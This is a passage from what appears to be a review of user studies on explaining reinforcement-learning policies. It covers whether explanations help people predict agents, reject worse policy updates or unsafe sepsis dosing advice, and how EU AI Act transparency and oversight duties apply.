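No explanation format had a significant effect on trust. Before making any predictions, some participants watched a video in which the car crashed, and others watched one in which it reached the finish line. The same policy drove the car in both videos. Seeing the crash gave people a worse attitude to the system but did not affect how well they predicted the car's moves.

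The study has two limitations. No group made the second set of predictions without an explanation, so part of the improvement could come from seeing the clips again, though this does not affect the comparison between formats. The policy was also a small tree specified by hand, so the explanations were exact, unlike those from a tree that imitates a network.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found large gains from a clearer format for explaining the behavior of teams of agents. Each agent acts on what it can see nearby, so the order in which the team completes its tasks can vary. The new explanations separate what must happen from what may happen. For example, two robots can complete task C only after task A, and task B may also have to come first. The researchers compared these explanations with an older single-agent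 method applied to each agent in turn.

In one study, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the old ones. In another, 21 people answered questions about when agents do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. The gains were more than two standard deviations for each type of question.

We can't tell from these figures how much the explanations help compared with having no explanation. The older method was also at a disadvantage, because it describes each agent separately and many questions were about how the agents work together. Participants could see the explanation as they answered, so the studies mainly measured whether people could read it correctly. Operators need to be able to do that, but they also need to notice when the team's plan is bad.

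### Explanations during teamwork

Reading an explanation takes people's attention away from their task. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) measured this drawback and the benefit of explanations in separate experiments using the building game Minecraft. A computer-controlled teammate collected materials and the person built a house.

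In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games and answered questions every two minutes. Some games included a short message about what the teammate was doing, some included its full decision tree, and some included neither. Both explanations helped people understand how the teammate made decisions, but only the tree helped them predict its behaviour.

In the second experiment, 30 people played the game themselves. The 13 slower builders, whom the researchers call novices, finished the house faster with status messages than with no explanation. The tree didn't make them faster, even though it had helped more with prediction. The 17 faster builders, the experts, were slower with explanations than without. Experts also took longer when the display included the teammate's guesses about what they were doing. Paleja and colleagues think the experts already had a good enough idea of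 how a cooperative teammate would act, so reading about it only slowed them down.

The split between novices and experts calls for some caution because the researchers made it after finding two clusters in the participants' solo building times, and each group was small. The teammate also followed rules the researchers had written by hand.

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) used a trained policy instead. Their 38 participants, most of them experienced gamers, cooked with an agent in the fast-moving game Overcooked. The part of the policy that chose the agent's next subtask also supplied the explanations, such as that the agent's goal was to put an onion in the pot. A constant stream of these messages had overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so the program sent them only at important moments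 and at least six seconds apart. One group read the messages, another heard them and a third got none.

People without explanations scored 125 on average and people with explanations scored 114, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.136). Explanations may still make a difference, since the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. With so few people, the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 14 points. Fernandes and Sardinha say their sample was too small to detect effects of the size they observed.

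Scores rose by 11.2 points per session with spoken messages, 8.0 with written ones and 5.4 with none. These differences were not significant either, but they are a reason to run longer studies, since explanations might slow people down at first and help them later. Several people in the text group said they had not noticed the messages until later sessions, so the messages could not have helped them before then, however good they were.

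A team's score is a poor measure of justified trust because it reflects both what people learned about the agent and how long they spent learning it. Neither game tested whether people could recognise and stop a bad decision.

### Recognising a change for the worse

One experiment directly tested whether explanations make people's trust justified. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked people to judge whether a new version of a policy was better than the old one. Operators face the same question whenever engineers retrain a policy.

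The agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected its actions, and a program proposed a different policy that agreed with their corrections. The researchers warned them that this could make the agent better or worse. Participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The clips came from one of three places:

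- the board on which the participant had just corrected the agent;
- a randomly chosen board;
- the board on which the two policies' scores differed most.

The researchers judged each choice by the policies' average scores on 18 boards. When the new policy was worse, people who saw the board with the greatest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the familiar board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. The update may well have fixed the mistake that the participant had corrected on the familiar board while making the policy worse on other boards.

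A fourth group saw no clips, but its members could not reject updates, so the study does not show how well people judge updates without an explanation. In that group, 65% of updates improved the average score, so someone who accepted every update would be right 65% of the time but would never catch a harmful one. A better comparison group would have received the same notice and been able to reject updates.

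At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent should play a round for a bonus. This measures reliance, because a wrong choice costs money. Among people who had seen the boards with the greatest difference, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't. The other groups didn't show this pattern. This suggests that people in the first group were better at judging when to rely on the agent, but doesn't prove it, because letting the agent play is the right choice only if it would outscore the participant, and the researchers didn't compare the agents with the participants, only with each other. On average, participants thought they played better than their agents.

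Choosing a design by satisfaction ratings would have led to the wrong choice. The three groups that saw clips were about equally satisfied. People who saw the familiar board agreed more strongly that the clips showed how their feedback had changed the agent, but they were much worse at noticing harm.

To use this method, engineers need to know where two policies differ most. Solomon and colleagues found this by scoring both policies with the true rewards. For a driving policy, the scores would have to come from a simulator that includes the dangerous situations.

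### Can trust ratings show calibration?

Several of these experiments also measured how much people said they trusted the agent. In Minecraft, people trusted the teammate more with the tree than without an explanation when the display showed only the teammate's own decision rules. Boggess and colleagues found higher trust with their new answers to questions, but not with their new summaries. Neither the StarCraft explanations nor the four descriptions of the motorway car had a significant effect on trust.

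The Minecraft teammate followed the same rules in every condition, so it was equally trustworthy in all of them. The extra trust was an improvement only if people had trusted it too little before. The experts had a practical reason for doubt, because they built more slowly with the explanations.

CausalXRL and *ReShap* also each report a small study with people. The *ReShap* study includes a task called "trust calibration", in which participants rate their trust. Trust is calibrated when it is high where a policy is good and low where it is bad, so whether the ratings can show calibration depends on what participants are rating.

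Suppose one lunar lander succeeds in 95 of 100 landings and another in 60, and people without an explanation rate their trust in both at 5 out of 7. An explanation that raises both ratings to 6 increases trust but doesn't improve calibration, whereas one that changes them to 6 and 3 does. To detect this difference, researchers need participants to rate policies or decisions of known and varying quality, and they need to report those ratings separately, because an average rating for one policy can't show calibration.

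Even with separate ratings, nobody can say what number out of 7 a policy with 95 successful landings deserves. Researchers could instead ask people how many of the next 100 landings they expect each policy to complete, and compare the answers with 95 and 60.

*ReShap* also leaves open what people are being asked to trust. Participants saw only the top three levels of the substitute tree for Ms Pac-Man, so they could not work out where the full tree fails or where the network would act differently.

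### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they gave people different jobs and compared the explanations with different things.

| Study | People | What they did | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 | Watched, then predicted | No explanation | Better predictions |
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 | Watched, predicted and described | No explanation | Better descriptions, mixed predictions |
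| Tambwekar and Gombolay | 231 | Watched and predicted | Other formats | Best predictions with trees |
| Boggess and colleagues | 20 and 21 | Read and answered questions | An older method | More correct answers |
| Paleja and colleagues | 30 | Played | No explanation | Novices faster, experts slower |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | 38 | Played | No explanation | No significant difference |
| Solomon and colleagues | 280 | Compared policies | Less informative clips | More harmful updates rejected |

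Explanations helped most clearly when people had no other task at the same time. In both games where people received explanations while playing, experienced players did no better with them, and in Minecraft they did worse. A doctor reviewing a recommended dose is more like the people who watched clips, and a driver is more like the players, so an explanation that works for one may be useless or harmful for the other.

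Attention may also account for why findings on expertise seem to conflict. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between StarCraft experience and prediction scores, while Minecraft experts lost time. The StarCraft participants only watched, so reading an explanation did not interrupt anything. Experience with an explanation's format is also separate from experience with the task, since someone who knows programming may find a decision tree easy to read without knowing anything about driving.

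The size of the gains depends on the comparison, because it is easier to improve on a confusing explanation than on a participant's own common sense. For four of the 14 decisions in Anderson and colleagues' game, at least 75% of people given no explanation predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. An operator probably needs most help with the decisions that common sense gets wrong, such as those that reflect the agent's indifference to tanks, and a test of easy cases would not measure that benefit.

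The studies agree most clearly that people's ratings often don't match how much an explanation helps them. People preferred text to the tree, although the tree helped them more. Participants were also as satisfied with clips that hid a policy's decline as with clips that exposed it, and thought well of a teammate whose explanations slowed some of them down. In the StarCraft building task, however, people both preferred the distal explanations and did better with them. A designer who has only ratings therefore can't tell whether an explanation helps.

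There is far less evidence on the question that matters most for safety. Only Solomon and colleagues reported how often people rejected a worse policy, and they tested whole policies in a simple grid, not single decisions under time pressure. Their participants were online workers, and none of the other experiments tested people who supervise such systems for a living. Professional operators know their task much better, so they may notice errors that these participants missed, but they may also have less time and patience for an explanation.

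## Evidence and legal duties in hospitals, control rooms and vehicles

Intensive-care doctors treat sepsis by giving fluids to raise the patient's blood pressure, adding vasopressors if that isn't enough. Doctors still debate the best balance between the two, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), and over 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital. A learned policy might improve on current practice, but it is hard for doctors to tell when the policy is wrong because there is often no clear right dose.

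### The AI Clinician

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends doses of both treatments. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 patients from hospitals in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). The developers split each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar states. The policy recommends one pair of doses for each group.

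*Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* summarises the original AI Clinician results. The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given, and patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations survived most often. This doesn't prove that the recommended doses were better, because doctors may have given unusual doses to patients who were already more likely to die.

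Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, call evaluating reinforcement-learning policies for sepsis treatment a severe challenge because sepsis is so poorly understood. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, assessed the safety of one such policy, the AI Clinician, using four clinical hazards. A review of sepsis treatment, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), still calls for careful validation and prospective evaluation before hospitals use such policies.

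### Does an explanation change the dose?

Nagendran and colleagues tested the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor saw 16 patient cases on a computer, four of them for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Every case included the patient's data. Some also included either the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, a recommendation from the AI Clinician's trained policy, or that recommendation with an explanation.

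The table shows how far the average doses differed from those chosen with the patient's data alone.

| Added information | Fluid, ml per hour | p | Vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| Recommendation | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation made little further difference. The figures count increases and decreases alike, so they measure influence on prescribing rather than improvement. Nobody knows the right doses for these patients, so the experiment could not measure whether doctors' trust was justified.

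The explanation was also very limited, because it only listed the five features on which the patient was most typical of their group. This helps explain why the program put the patient in that group, but not why it recommends a particular dose for the group. A doctor could learn that the patient's heart rate was typical and still not know why the policy recommended more vasopressor. Several doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. The result is a reason to doubt this kind of explanation, but we can infer little from it about Shapley values of the Q-value or counterfactuals, which explain different things.

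Doctors took about 80 seconds per case with or without the explanation. Afterwards, senior doctors rated the explanation's usefulness at 1.97 out of 5 on average, and doctors in training rated it at 2.22. These ratings did not correlate with how closely doctors followed the explained recommendations, so a hospital could not use them to predict how much the explanation would influence doctors.

Doses varied less from one doctor to another when the recommended dose was lower than doctors would usually give. They varied more when it was higher, perhaps because some doctors followed the advice and others didn't.

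### Safe and unsafe recommendations

A study of whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice needs to include bad advice, as *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) did. In the study, 19 intensive-care physicians treated six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart, while an experimenter played the nurse. The physicians chose their doses, saw a recommendation with explanations on a large screen, and then confirmed or changed the doses.

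The researchers invented the recommendations, so none came from a trained policy. For each physician, four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Four explanations appeared at the same time, all of types used with reinforcement learning:

- a description in words of the difference in Q-value between the recommended action and the alternatives;
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death;
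- the five most important features;
- the three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a significant difference that the researchers attribute almost entirely to the recommendation itself. Each explanation also got more looks when the advice was unsafe (94 compared with 75), but the study was too small to tell whether this was due to chance.

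The physicians generally resisted the unsafe vasopressor doses. On average, their final prescriptions differed from the unsafe advice by 0.30 micrograms per kg per minute, and from the safe advice by only 0.04. For fluids, the differences were similar, at 155 and 171 ml per hour. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations contributed to this resistance.

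The explanations probably couldn't have contributed much, because the researchers showed the same ones for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A real Q-value difference would depend on the recommended dose and might look odd for a dangerous one, but these explanations contained no such clue. The study therefore shows that physicians can recognise extreme doses, but it doesn't test whether a faithful explanation would help them recognise less obvious mistakes.

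The researchers kept the explanations the same to avoid needing more groups of physicians. A larger experiment could compare safe and unsafe advice from a trained policy, each with its real explanation, a poor explanation or none.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) also used six simulated patients. Physicians changed at least one dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's advice. Before seeing it, they had prescribed widely different doses for the same patient. This variation makes disagreement with a policy harder to use as a warning sign, because a physician may disagree at least as much with a colleague.

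### Other evidence from medicine

Clinicians can also miss bad advice in tasks with a known answer. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), clinicians chose antidepressants using recommendations that five experts had judged correct or incorrect. Explanations of the recommendations did not stop them from following the incorrect ones.

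Explanations may work better when clinicians can check them. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports that verifiable explanations encouraged people to look back at the evidence in a chest X-ray. Someone reading an X-ray can check whether a shadow is where the explanation places it, but a doctor can't check a dose's expected return by looking at the patient.

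People can make better decisions overall while also being unnecessarily cautious more often. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), participants recommended a further test for 51% of patients without strep throat when the system showed how much each feature had contributed to its prediction, compared with 30% when they used a standard clinical score. Extra throat tests do little harm, but needlessly overriding a dosing policy could harm a patient.

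The antidepressant, X-ray and strep throat studies show how clinicians use explained advice. None of them involved policies trained by reinforcement learning, and they do not show how well clinicians can judge a plan that unfolds over several hours.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers look for conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, and instruct pilots how to avoid them. MAHALO, a European research project, tested two ways of making AI advice on conflicts more acceptable. One was "conformance", how closely the advice matched the controller's own way of solving the conflict. The other was transparency, how much the display showed about the advice.

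The project ended with trials involving 35 working controllers in two EU countries, according to *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU partnership that funded the project, identifies the countries as Italy and Sweden. In real-time simulations, the controllers received advice from a model fitted to the individual controller, a model of the group's average choices, or an optimised model. The display showed the advice as simple lines, a more detailed diagram, or a diagram with text.

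Each controller experienced different levels of both conformance and transparency, so this design can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of advice that feels familiar. The hospital experiments were not designed to separate these effects.

The advice came from trained models, but not always from a reinforcement-learning policy. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* describes a system that combined supervised learning with a form of Q-learning that starts from human demonstrations. The personalised solutions came from supervised learning on each controller's earlier decisions, so they imitated that controller's habits.

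According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, MAHALO set out to measure effects on controllers' understanding, trust, acceptance, workload and performance. Higher acceptance would be weak evidence that their trust was justified. Personalised advice is easy to accept, but it may repeat the controller's own mistakes, and an explanation in familiar terms could make those mistakes harder to notice.

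### Explanations without operators

Other work applies explanation methods to realistic systems without testing how professionals use the explanations. Project Bluebird, a British partnership that includes the air traffic company NATS, trained an agent to manage aircraft in a simulation of London's airspace built with data from over 20 million flights. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* presents the agent as a case study in explainability. It covers how to build and justify such an agent, but not whether controllers given explanations would catch its mistakes.

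*Smart Imitator* (2025) compares learned policies for sepsis and diabetes with doctors' actual treatments. Like the AI Clinician, the sepsis policies recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This comparison can show a doctor where a policy departs from usual practice, but not how the doctor would respond to its advice.

The analyses of power-grid controllers and air compressors described earlier are of the same kind. In driving, Tambwekar and Gombolay tested explanations on online workers, and AXIS used a language model to judge its explanations. None of these results show how a grid operator in a control room or a professional driver would use an explanation.

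### What simulations leave out

Real work often leaves less time for explanations than these experiments did. In the computer experiment, doctors could consider one patient at a time without interruptions, and in the simulated ward each patient took about five minutes. An air traffic controller has to watch other aircraft while reading an explanation. Explanations made experienced Minecraft players build more slowly, and they could slow controllers too.

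But doctors on a real ward have information that these experiments lacked. They can watch how a patient responds to treatment, examine the patient again and ask colleagues, which may reveal a policy's mistake even if its explanation doesn't.

Expertise may help people reject bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a radiology study in which specialists were considerably better at rejecting poor advice than other doctors, though some still followed it. In their own experiment, years of experience were almost unrelated to how closely doctors followed the AI Clinician. Specialists may have less of an advantage when even they don't know the right dose. Both sepsis experiments recruited doctors who were easy to reach, and those in the eye-tracking study averaged only 3.6 years of intensive-care experience.

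In a simulation, no patient can die and the doctor isn't accountable for the dose. In a real hospital, a doctor who rejects a recommendation usually gives standard care instead, which Nagendran and colleagues consider less dangerous, at least legally. Doctors might therefore reject more good advice than they do in experiments. They might also follow more bad advice if the hospital expects them to justify every recommendation they reject. We can't tell from laboratory results which effect is stronger.

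### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Most of these duties fall on the companies that develop the systems (providers), and some fall on the organisations that use them (deployers), such as hospitals.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to explain its output. The article does not prescribe a method of explanation or expressly require an explanation of every decision.

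Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements are close to the conditions for justified trust.

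Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision, not the operator, the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure such as power grids. A patient could use it after a decision by an emergency triage system, which is on the list, but not after one by a dosing policy that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

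### New dates for high-risk systems

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws.

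The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure under the earlier date and medical devices under the later one. However, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk. The table therefore assumes that each policy qualifies as high-risk.

| Policy | Articles 13 and 14 | Right to an explanation under Article 86? |
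|---|---|---|
| Drug dosing, as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 | No, unless Annex III also lists the use |
| Emergency patient triage | From 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Safety control of a power grid | From 2 December 2027 | No |
| Driving, as part of a vehicle | Not directly; vehicle law is to adopt similar requirements | No |
| Air traffic control | Not directly; aviation rules must take the requirements into account | No |

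The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

For systems that a company put on the market before the relevant date, the rules generally apply only once the company significantly changes the design. Engineers who retrain a policy would have to establish whether retraining counts as such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

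The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit some duties for medical devices, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product-safety law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its own framework, which distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that acts under human oversight, and advanced automation with little or no human involvement. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) states that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context". A controller with seconds to act would therefore need a different explanation of the same decision than an investigator with weeks to study it. EASA also warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in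 the loop" is not enough.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft of its wider technical guidance that adds reinforcement learning, and accepted comments until 12 August. Developers of reinforcement-learning policies for aviation can therefore work from a proposed approach, but can't yet treat it as a settled route to certification.

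Explanation is only one part of that approach. In the previous issue of the guidance, from March 2024, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system may operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and monitor the system for unfamiliar inputs. Applied to driving, these checks could reveal that a car's driving system had been trained without pedestrians.

### Would an explanation method be enough?

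None of the methods described so far would satisfy Articles 13 and 14 on its own. Shapley values can help an operator interpret a recommendation, but they don't describe the policy's known risks or provide a way to stop it. A map of situations where the policy fails would help with the instructions that Article 13 requires, but its accuracy would depend on which situations the engineers had tested. A shield can block some dangerous actions automatically, but the operator still needs to be able to override the policy when the shield's model is wrong.

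Adapting explanations to an operator's beliefs could help the operator notice over-reliance, or increase it if the explainer is trained with the wrong reward. A provider would need to test the whole setup, including the display, the operator's training and the time available, with people who do the job. The two sepsis experiments are a start, but neither included both a trained policy's mistakes and faithful explanations of them.

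Where Article 86 applies, the explanation also has to cover what people did with the system's output. Suppose a triage system gives a patient low priority, and a nurse examines the patient and accepts that priority. Shapley values could show that the patient's normal blood pressure lowered the priority. The hospital would still have to explain how much weight the nurse gave to the system and what else she or he considered.
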